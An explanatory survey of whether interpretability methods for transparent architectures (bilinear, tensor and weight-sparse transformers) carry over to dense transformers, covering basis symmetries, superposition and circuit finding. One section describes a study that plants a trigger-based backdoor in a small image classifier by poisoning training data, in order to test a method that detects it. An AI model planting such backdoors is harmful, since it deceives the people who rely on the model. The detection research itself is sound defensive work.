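# Whether interpretability methods for transparent architectures extend to models that do not expose their coordinates

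## What it means for a model to expose its coordinates

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. At every stage of that computation, the network's internal state is a list of numbers, each a position along an axis. The set of axes is the state's *coordinates*, or basis. In most language models, nobody can say what any one of these numbers means. For many of them the question has no good answer, because a different set of axes would give exactly the same model.

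Some researchers therefore build networks that are easier to interpret. A *transparent architecture* is a network whose design or training makes some of its internal variables or weights directly analysable. Examples are bilinear networks, which use products in place of the usual nonlinear functions, transformers whose training forces most weights to zero, and language models that pass their computation through named concepts. The models in general use are *dense transformers*, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. (Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights on each token, but they count as dense here because they pose the same problem.) Whether methods for transparent networks also work on dense ones depends a good deal on what a dense transformer leaves undetermined, which researchers can now state fairly exactly.

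### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A transformer first looks up a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer adds something to that vector, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate.

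Most layers contain an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads multiplies the residual vector by small matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head copies to the first. The head then multiplies the copied value by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. The textbook nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

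### Why the residual stream has no natural axes

Suppose one layer writes into the residual stream with a matrix A and a later layer reads from it with a matrix B. The later layer receives BA applied to whatever the earlier layer produced. For any rotation R, with reverse rotation Rᵀ, we can replace A with RA and B with BRᵀ. The product stays the same, since RᵀR is the identity and so (BRᵀ)(RA) = BA. The rotation can therefore change the numbers in the residual stream without changing what the later layer receives.

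For example, suppose a stream has only two numbers, where a means "the text is French" and b means "the text is a question". Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns them into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Each new number mixes the two meanings, but the rotated model gives the same answer as the original on every input. A change of weights like this, which alters the internal coordinates but not the outputs, is called a *function-preserving symmetry*. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same axes, though researchers can measure the rotation between them.

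Reading and writing alone would allow R to be any invertible matrix, but normalisation restricts it to rotations. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the residual vector by its root-mean-square size before each block. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after the division. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, depends on this fact. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which is tied to a particular axis. However, the gains form a diagonal matrix, which can be multiplied into the next reading matrix beforehand.

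The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) kept LayerNorm as it is and found that any rotation still works if it leaves that vector where it was, so only one direction among hundreds or thousands is fixed. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, removes this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm one. The same rotation normally has to apply at every layer, because all layers add to one running sum. SliceGPT adds an extra matrix to the residual connection so that it can use different rotations at different depths.

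In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the rotation on a transformer with about 200 million parameters and a version of RMSNorm. They multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The baseline test loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotations changed it by less than a different random seed does, so the symmetry survives rounding error in practice.

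### What the architecture does fix

MLP neurons are different because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it and rotating after it can give different results. For example, a 90-degree rotation R sends x = (1, −1) to (1, 1), so ReLU(Rx) = (1, 1). But ReLU(x) = (1, 0), which R sends to (0, 1). No later matrix can correct this difference for all inputs. When x = (−1, −1), ReLU(x) is zero while ReLU(Rx) is (1, 0), and no matrix maps zero to a nonzero vector. An elementwise function thus gives the neurons a *privileged basis*, a coordinate system that the architecture or the training singles out. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make a model's numbers easier to compress, has the same limitation. Its method can undo a rotation of the MLP's hidden activations in the matrix that follows, but cannot fully absorb the rotation into the weights.

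Even neurons can be changed in some ways without affecting what the model computes. They can be reordered, and with ReLU, a neuron's incoming weights can be doubled if its outgoing weights are halved. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries. Whether rescaling works depends on the activation function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, does not allow it. SwiGLU, which Llama-style models use, multiplies a gate by a second linear projection of the input, and that projection can be scaled up if the output matrix is scaled down to match.

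Inside an attention head there is much more slack. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so only the product of the query and key matrices counts, and one can put any invertible matrix into one of them and the matching inverse into the other. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, build on an earlier theorem that these maps, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of plain attention, apart from degenerate choices of weights. (François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give only rotations for queries and keys, because they apply one and the same matrix to both.)

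Rotary position encoding, now standard, removes most of the query-key freedom. It rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that their dot product depends on how far apart the tokens are. Because this rotation sits between the query and key matrices, a general invertible map no longer cancels. Tran and colleagues show that the only remaining freedom is one rotation and one scaling in each two-coordinate plane. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding does not reduce the freedom on the value-output side.

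The coordinates are fixed at the model's input and output, because each input vector and each output score belongs to a particular token.

| Part of a dense transformer | What can change while all outputs stay the same |
|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Nothing |
| MLP neurons | Their order, and for some nonlinear functions their scale |
| Query and key spaces | Any invertible map per head; with rotary encoding, a rotation and a scaling per plane |
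| Value and output spaces | Any invertible map per head |
| Residual stream | One rotation, shared by all layers |

By van Nierop's count, the continuous freedoms make up only 1.3% of GPT-2's 117 million parameters and 0.3% of LLaMA's 65 billion. (The LLaMA count, 201 million, is too high because it ignores that model's rotary encoding, which allows a smaller set of query-key maps and brings the count down to roughly 118 million.) But these small shares understate how much the freedoms matter for interpretation. The shared rotation accounts for fewer than 300,000 of GPT-2's parameters, and it is enough to make almost every direction in the residual stream as good an axis as any other.

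Rescaling weights can also change an importance ranking without changing the model's function. One way to rank attention heads by importance is to compare the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in their weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant preserves the function but scales the two gradients in opposite directions, so the head's rank can change.

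### The mark left by the optimiser

The rotation symmetry is a property of the architecture, and training partly breaks it. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues later found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that equals 3 for a bell curve. The activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

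The outliers remained after the researchers removed LayerNorm's dependence on the axes. When they inserted fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream and the loss was as good as before, so the outliers were not necessary for performance. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the standard optimiser, but they did not claim to have proved that it was the cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size, so it works axis by axis.

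In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a very small model (12 million parameters) on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

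*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains mathematically why Adam depends on the choice of axes. Adam squares the gradient coordinate by coordinate, so reordering the axes or flipping their signs does not change the function it learns, but a general rotation can. Gradient descent and newer optimisers such as Muon and Shampoo learn the same function even after a rotation. Singh tested pairs of transformers that began as the same function but had differently rotated attention heads. The pairs continued to match under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. The test rotated only the attention heads, so it supports the account of the residual stream only by analogy. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam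 trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space.

Heavy tails are evidence that some axes of the residual stream are special, but a special axis need not have a single meaning. These experiments therefore do not show that Adam's bias toward certain axes gives the residual stream a readable basis.

### Superposition, and layers that do not combine

Arbitrary axes are often confused with two other obstacles: superposition, and nonlinear functions that prevent the layers from combining into a single expression a person could read. Solving one of these three problems may not help with the other two.

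A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. When the first two are active together, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both active features are read at half their true strength. Superposition causes little error as long as features rarely occur together, which is why theories of superposition assume that features are sparse.

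In the French-question example, each coordinate also mixed two meanings, but rotating the axes back by 45 degrees separated them completely. No rotation can separate three features in two dimensions, because there are only two axes. So fixing the axes does not determine what they mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture sets the axes of MLP neurons, training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. Describing superposed features requires more directions than the space has dimensions, and sparsity might make that set of directions unique.

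Researchers find many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. This does not prove superposition, since merely rotated features would produce it too, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns against the inference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists rotation, redundancy from training noise and shortage of dimensions as competing explanations, and reports that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Some of the evidence may not concern meaning, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons that fire for both senses of words such as "bank" respond to the word form, whatever the sense. Superposition does occur in toy models, but its extent in large ones is less certain than usually claimed.

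The remaining obstacle is easiest to understand by first looking at models that don't have it, such as the small transformers with attention and no MLPs studied in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021). With no layers, such a model is the product of two matrices, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors into scores. This product is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each head in an added attention layer contributes another term to the scores. One table gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another, and a second table determines which tokens the head attends to. The rows and columns of all these tables correspond to tokens, so rotating the residual stream leaves the tables unchanged, and it doesn't matter that the stream's axes are arbitrary.

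An MLP with ReLU neurons stops the expansion of a model's output into separate paths. If one earlier layer contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the ReLU of the sum is 0, but the sum of the two ReLUs is 1, so the neuron's output does not split into a part due to each layer. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. If the neuron instead multiplied two linear functions of its input, the product would expand into a separate term for every pair of contributions, as in (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. Bilinear networks are designed around this property.

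### Two senses of scaling

Asking whether an interpretability method scales can mean two things. One is whether a transparent model, such as a bilinear or sparse network, would still train well and remain readable with billions of parameters, and how much extra compute it would need. The other is whether the method works on a dense model that somebody else has already trained. Scaling up a transparent model is no evidence that the method works on such a dense model, because the larger transparent model still gets its coordinates from its own design.

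*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) removes the rotational freedom inside attention heads by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values during training. A space of d dimensions needs at least d independent bias directions, because with only one, the head can still rotate around it. The method is simple and might work at any model size, but the biases have to be present while the model trains. The weights of a model trained without them contain no such biases to use as a reference for its coordinates.

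*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues for designing transparent architectures because it holds that superposition results from permissive architectures and is not inevitable. That may be right, but toy models suggest that superposition increases capacity, so designing it away could reduce performance. The argument also concerns models that nobody has built yet. In an existing dense model, the architecture supplies the tokens at the input and output and the neurons in between, which have no inherent order, but coordinates for the residual stream have to come from the data, the task, a second model, or an added assumption such as sparsity.

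## Bilinear and tensor transformers

A *bilinear layer* is an MLP that uses multiplication in place of ReLU, so its output still expands into separate terms. It applies two weight matrices, W and V, to the same input x and multiplies the results entry by entry to give (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). A third matrix, P, maps the products back to the residual stream.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers to make MLPs easier to analyse. He noted that in language models of about 120 million parameters, they had done at least as well as ReLU layers of the same size. He then expanded a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP. The MLP's input is the sum of the token's own vector and what each attention head copies in, so its output splits into terms for the token paired with itself, the token paired with each head, and each pair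 of heads. This extends the token tables of attention-only models to a model with an MLP, but it takes as given the attention patterns, which still come from a softmax (the function that turns dot products into positive weights summing to 1). Sharkey left the lengthy expansion of deeper models to the reader.

### From weights to eigenvectors

A neuron in a bilinear layer computes (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are its rows in W and V. Multiplying this out gives a term wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of input coordinates i and j. The coefficients of all the neurons form a *third-order tensor*, a three-dimensional table with one index for the output and two for the input coordinates. The table is the same for every input and describes the layer completely.

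To read the table, we choose an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of the digit 5. Adding up what every neuron contributes along u gives a square matrix Q, and the layer's output along u is xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of the entries (i, j) and (j, i) matters, so we can replace both with their average and make Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, and the output becomes

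λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

with no terms that mix two eigenvectors. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few directions explain nearly everything the layer does along u.

For example, suppose a layer has one neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that it computes x₁x₂. After averaging, Q has ½ in its two off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. On the input (1, 0), the two eigenvectors contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. On (1, 1), they contribute 1 and 0. The layer is an AND gate for two features, but each eigenvector mixes them. So eigenvectors can describe a layer's computation exactly even when they are not the features the layer uses.

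The same function could come from two neurons, one squaring (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the other squaring (x₁ − x₂)/2 with an output weight of −1. The weights look different but Q is the same, so the analysis doesn't depend on how the computation is divided among neurons. It doesn't need natural axes in the residual stream either, because rotating the stream rotates the eigenvectors with it and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, though it does still need u.

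### Image classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first applied the analysis to image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, where each class score supplies an output direction. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. On pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

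A pattern that looks like a digit might still play no part in the model's decision. To test this, the researchers used the eigenvectors to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. From the top ten positive eigenvectors, they computed masks that each activate one eigenvector and none of the others, then added these masks to the images. Designing the masks required no training and no runs of the model. The masks lowered accuracy more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they shifted the wrong answers toward the intended digit. In a model trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also revealed overfitting to rarely used pixels at the edge of the image, and masks restricted to those pixels also worked. These results are good evidence that the eigenvectors describe the model's computation.

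Another experiment shows more clearly that the method is limited to bilinear models. Stephen Casper had published a trained MNIST classifier and challenged researchers to work out its labelling rule, which was whether an image resembled either a particular "1" or the negative of that "1". Casper's network isn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues could not apply the method to it and had to train a bilinear classifier on the same task. In that classifier, one eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue, and it was a picture of the target "1". (A squared term responds equally to an image and its negative, so one eigenvector is enough.) But the bilinear classifier may solve the task in a different way from Casper's network.

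### Where the output directions come from

Most layers in a language model feed into later layers, so u can't be taken from a list of classes. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, using bilinear MLPs and ordinary attention. They then found directions for the MLPs' inputs and outputs by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

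They then found a circuit for negation in layer 4. One output feature, called "not-good", responds to words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words. Its largest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature for negative sentiment, and neither has much effect alone. The matrix for this output has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which is almost the pattern of x₁x₂ in the example above. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors and their contributions cancel, but adding a negation word makes the positive contribution larger than the negative one. Using only these two eigenvectors, they predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

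The paper acknowledges that this circuit was cherry-picked. Its abstract describes finding such circuits "directly from the weights alone", but that is true only of the interactions between features, because the features came from SAEs trained on activations from roughly 150 million tokens of text.

In the story model and two models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text, a single eigenvector predicted an SAE feature's activations with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. The computation behind a typical feature therefore seems simple, but this depends a good deal on the SAE. In the 335-million-parameter model, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error, the usual measure of SAE quality, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The transformer's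 weights did not change, so here too, how simple they look depends on which output directions one examines.

One can also find output directions from the tensor itself, using a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by the size of their effect. On MNIST, the first direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5), but the less important directions were harder to describe. Sharkey had anticipated this problem in 2023, writing that linear transformations imply no privileged basis, so the choice of directions will always be somewhat arbitrary. He suggested using the data to find statistically independent directions.

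Superposition adds a further difficulty because eigenvectors are perpendicular and superposed features are not. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, suppose a layer's output along u is the sum of their squared strengths. The matrix Q is then 3/2 times the identity, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. Q cannot identify the three features, because the output depends only on the length of x and any other three directions at the same angles would give the same function. Evidence for the features would have to come from other outputs or from the data. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, especially when many eigenvalues are large.

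### Deeper stacks

A stack of bilinear layers is still a polynomial. One layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two layers give products of up to four inputs, and L layers give products of up to 2ᴸ. Nobody can write out the tensor of such a stack in full. With 256 inputs and three layers, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output. Researchers have to work with the layers' own smaller tensors, which brings back the freedom to change the axes between layers. (Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, describe the same freedom in networks that engineers have "tensorised", which means factoring their weight matrices to save space and has nothing to do with bilinear layers.)

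*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that uses the whole network to choose the axes between layers. Starting at the input, it rewrites each layer in a standard form with perpendicular, unit-length directions and moves whatever is left over into the next layer. It then works back from the output, computing a matrix at each point between layers that measures how strongly the hidden directions affect the final result. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new axes, sorted by importance, and the unimportant ones can be dropped.

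The researchers tested this on a three-layer network that reads photographed house numbers with about 85% accuracy. They removed about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They would have missed this structure if they had looked at each layer separately, because the network then seemed to use 83 to 229 dimensions at different depths, compared with 2 to 13 when they took the whole network into account.

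A bilinear stack can supply axes for its middle layers without data or a dictionary of features, because the known outputs determine what matters in earlier layers. This goes beyond the single-layer analysis, but the axes are still perpendicular and ranked by importance. The test network was also unusually easy to interpret. In its first two layers, terms involving a constant input made up about 90% of the weight, so these layers were almost linear and the researchers could trace digit patterns directly back to the pixels. They expect more complicated interactions in deeper networks. They claim in the abstract that accuracy equals that of ordinary networks, but ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at every depth they tried.

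### Replacing softmax attention

A transformer with bilinear MLPs still contains softmax attention, which is not a polynomial because it exponentiates the query-key dot products and divides by the sum of the exponentials. *Bilinear attention* computes two sets of query-key dot products and multiplies them. Each dot product is quadratic in the input and the value is linear, so the result is a polynomial of degree five. A *tensor transformer* uses bilinear layers for both attention and MLPs.

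Making the MLP layers bilinear seems to sacrifice little performance. In Pearce and colleagues' tests with about 30 million parameters, a model with SwiGLU layers reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.336 and 1.337) because the bilinear layer runs slightly faster.

In 2026, Logan Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that those with bilinear attention, the tensor version, needed about 4% more data than those with softmax attention to reach the same loss. However, the bilinear models had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs counted a training step as equally fast for both kinds, even though softmax attention has optimised code and ran much faster on his hardware. His tensor models also normalised their queries and keys, so a small part of each was not a tensor network.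 At the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse, which he attributed to settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. He estimates that the tensor version is between 15% worse than softmax and 10% better.

Bilinear attention might have an advantage on long texts. Reordering the multiplications makes its compute grow in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute for softmax attention grows with the square of the length. For heads with 128 coordinates, the reordered version starts to need less compute at roughly 16,000 tokens, but it can represent a narrower range of attention patterns. None of these experiments was run at the scale of current frontier models, so it is unknown whether the disadvantage stays small at that scale.

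### Comparing whole networks

It is hard to tell whether two networks with different weights compute the same thing. Comparing weights can show differences that don't affect the output, and comparing outputs covers only the inputs tested. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) introduced *tensor similarity*, which extends cosine similarity from vectors to the tensors of entire networks. It can be calculated layer by layer without writing out the full tensors. In the Gaussian version, the inner product of the two tensors equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs over random Gaussian inputs. The central result is that the similarity equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

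One test used a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The researchers continued training a one-layer house-number classifier on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then tested how sharply each measure separates the checkpoints saved before the backdoor from those saved after it.

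| What the measure compares | Gap between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detects the change without data, but it does only modestly better than raw weights until one looks at the right digit. Checking all ten digits is easy. The measure had its largest advantage over an analyst who doesn't know the trigger, which is the realistic situation.

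The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. A score of 1 still shows that two networks compute the same function, but a low score does not show that they compute different ones. This is because making the full tensor symmetric would take too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrize each layer separately. For example, suppose one two-layer network squares x₁ and x₂ and multiplies the results, and another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and squares the result. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0 because their first layers have no interaction in common.

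The language test used a small, two-layer, attention-only model with 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed sharp transitions in training that other measures showed less clearly. The researchers did not work out what had changed at those transitions, and they acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at tracing them to particular components. It is also unclear how much weight to give random Gaussian inputs in a language model, since most of them correspond to no text. Including such inputs is useful for finding backdoors, but it could exaggerate differences that don't matter when judging whether two models handle English in the same way.

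### How close current models are to bilinear

Riggs argues that work on tensor transformers is relevant to "real" models because the two architectures are so similar. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use SwiGLU, which computes (Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx), where swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Removing the swish leaves a bilinear layer. Among other similarities, a hidden neuron in both kinds of layer can write strongly in either direction along its output vector, so one vector can have two opposite meanings.

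Bilinear layers omit SwiGLU's swish function, and this omission matters more than the formula suggests. Near zero, swish(z) is close to z/2, so a SwiGLU layer whose gate values all stayed there would be almost bilinear. But swish(3) is about 2.86 and swish(−3) is about −0.14, so a strongly negative gate value nearly switches the neuron off. In a bilinear layer, gate values of 3 and −3 have effects of equal size and opposite sign. A bilinear layer also gives the same output for x and −x, which SwiGLU does not. Whether a trained SwiGLU model is nearly bilinear therefore depends on its gate values on real text. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a pretrained SwiGLU model, to use bilinear MLPs with a small increase in loss, but this required changing the model.

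Even a close approximation would lose the exact algebra. Swish is not a polynomial, so a SwiGLU layer has no finite tensor that is valid for all inputs, and neither does softmax attention. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that writes an entire ordinary transformer as a tensor. That tensor changes with every input, so it describes the model's behaviour on only one text at a time. A bilinear network has a single tensor for every possible input, and all the weight-based results above depend on this. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name the reliance on polynomial networks as their main limitation, and they do not think that contemporary networks allow a similarity measure with the same combination of properties.

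They also argue that tensor transformers would be useful as test beds even if nobody adopted them at scale. Riggs, also a co-author of the tensor-similarity paper, wrote in 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and so could not present such models as a safe alternative. He considers them the easier case and thinks that a researcher who cannot solve a problem there is confused about something fundamental. Since the architecture has already removed the neuron axes and the awkward nonlinear functions, the remaining difficulty is probably finding meaningful directions inside the model, which is also a problem in dense transformers.

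## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Bilinear layers make a network's algebra readable but leave the axes of its residual stream arbitrary. In *weight-sparse transformers*, training forces most weights to zero, and the positions of the zeros give the residual stream a definite set of axes. These models keep softmax attention and the usual nonlinear functions, so their layers do not combine into a polynomial.

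### How zeros fix the axes

In the earlier example, the stream has two numbers, one for "French" and one for "question". If a layer writes each property into its own coordinate, its writing matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, which has two nonzero weights. A 45-degree rotation makes all four weights nonzero, each about 0.71 in size. The outputs can stay the same, but a training rule that allows only two nonzero weights in the matrix excludes the rotated version. In a large model with one nonzero weight in a thousand, a typical rotation would make almost every weight that reads from or writes to the stream nonzero. Apart from special cases, only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs preserve the number of zeros.

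The outliers left by Adam showed that an axis can be special without having a meaning. But a limit on nonzero weights also favors putting each concept on a single axis. Ten neurons need ten weights in total to read a concept that lies along one axis, but twenty if it lies across two, which leaves fewer weights for everything else. This pressure doesn't guarantee that the axes of a trained model have meanings, so experiments have to check whether they do.

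Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on these models, compares weight sparsity with two other kinds in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. If the neurons and residual coordinates are themselves the features, zero weights guarantee circuit sparsity. They also rule out *interference weights*, a term from Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, for interactions between interpretable components that pass through the residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Gao considers having to train a new model a downside, but an acceptable one because the circuits are so clean.

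### Training a sparse model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which the researchers call channels. Training was ordinary except that, after each step of the AdamW optimiser, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Every matrix, including the token embeddings, kept the same fraction of its entries. Zeroed weights still received gradients, so a weight could return at a later step if its update made it large enough to displace another.

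The model starts out dense, and the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also let each neuron and attention channel keep at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer of them stop responding to anything.

The models restrict activations less severely than weights, keeping only the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads from the stream, computes something or writes back. Like ReLU, this rule favours particular axes. The models use RMSNorm so that zero keeps a special meaning in the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which would turn zeros into other numbers. One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't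 need to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Finding circuits by pruning

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts responsible for particular behaviours. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, since ".add" should follow the name of a set and "+=" the name of a string.

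In their circuits, a *node* is a single neuron, a single coordinate of a query, key or value, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node an on-off switch and train the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training minimises a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the pretraining data, which is called *mean ablation*. The researchers usually look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

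Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the nodes were necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse.

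The researchers measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. In a dense model, almost all possible edges between nodes exist, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A 16-fold difference in edges could therefore correspond to a much smaller difference in nodes.

### Two circuits in detail

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Python code often contains an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, and the model's vocabulary has one token for the version with a double quote and another for the version with a single quote. The first MLP turns these tokens into two signals:

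- A quote detector, which is positive for both tokens.
- A quote classifier, which is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote.

Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the detector is active. It copies the classifier's value from there to the last token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote.

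The main components of this circuit (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. The researchers think this is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by reading the weights, without a task to guide the search. The other two examples are less encouraging. One of them, the circuit that tracks a variable's type, passes through seven attention channels with 100 edges, and the researchers think it may be difficult to understand without task-specific data.

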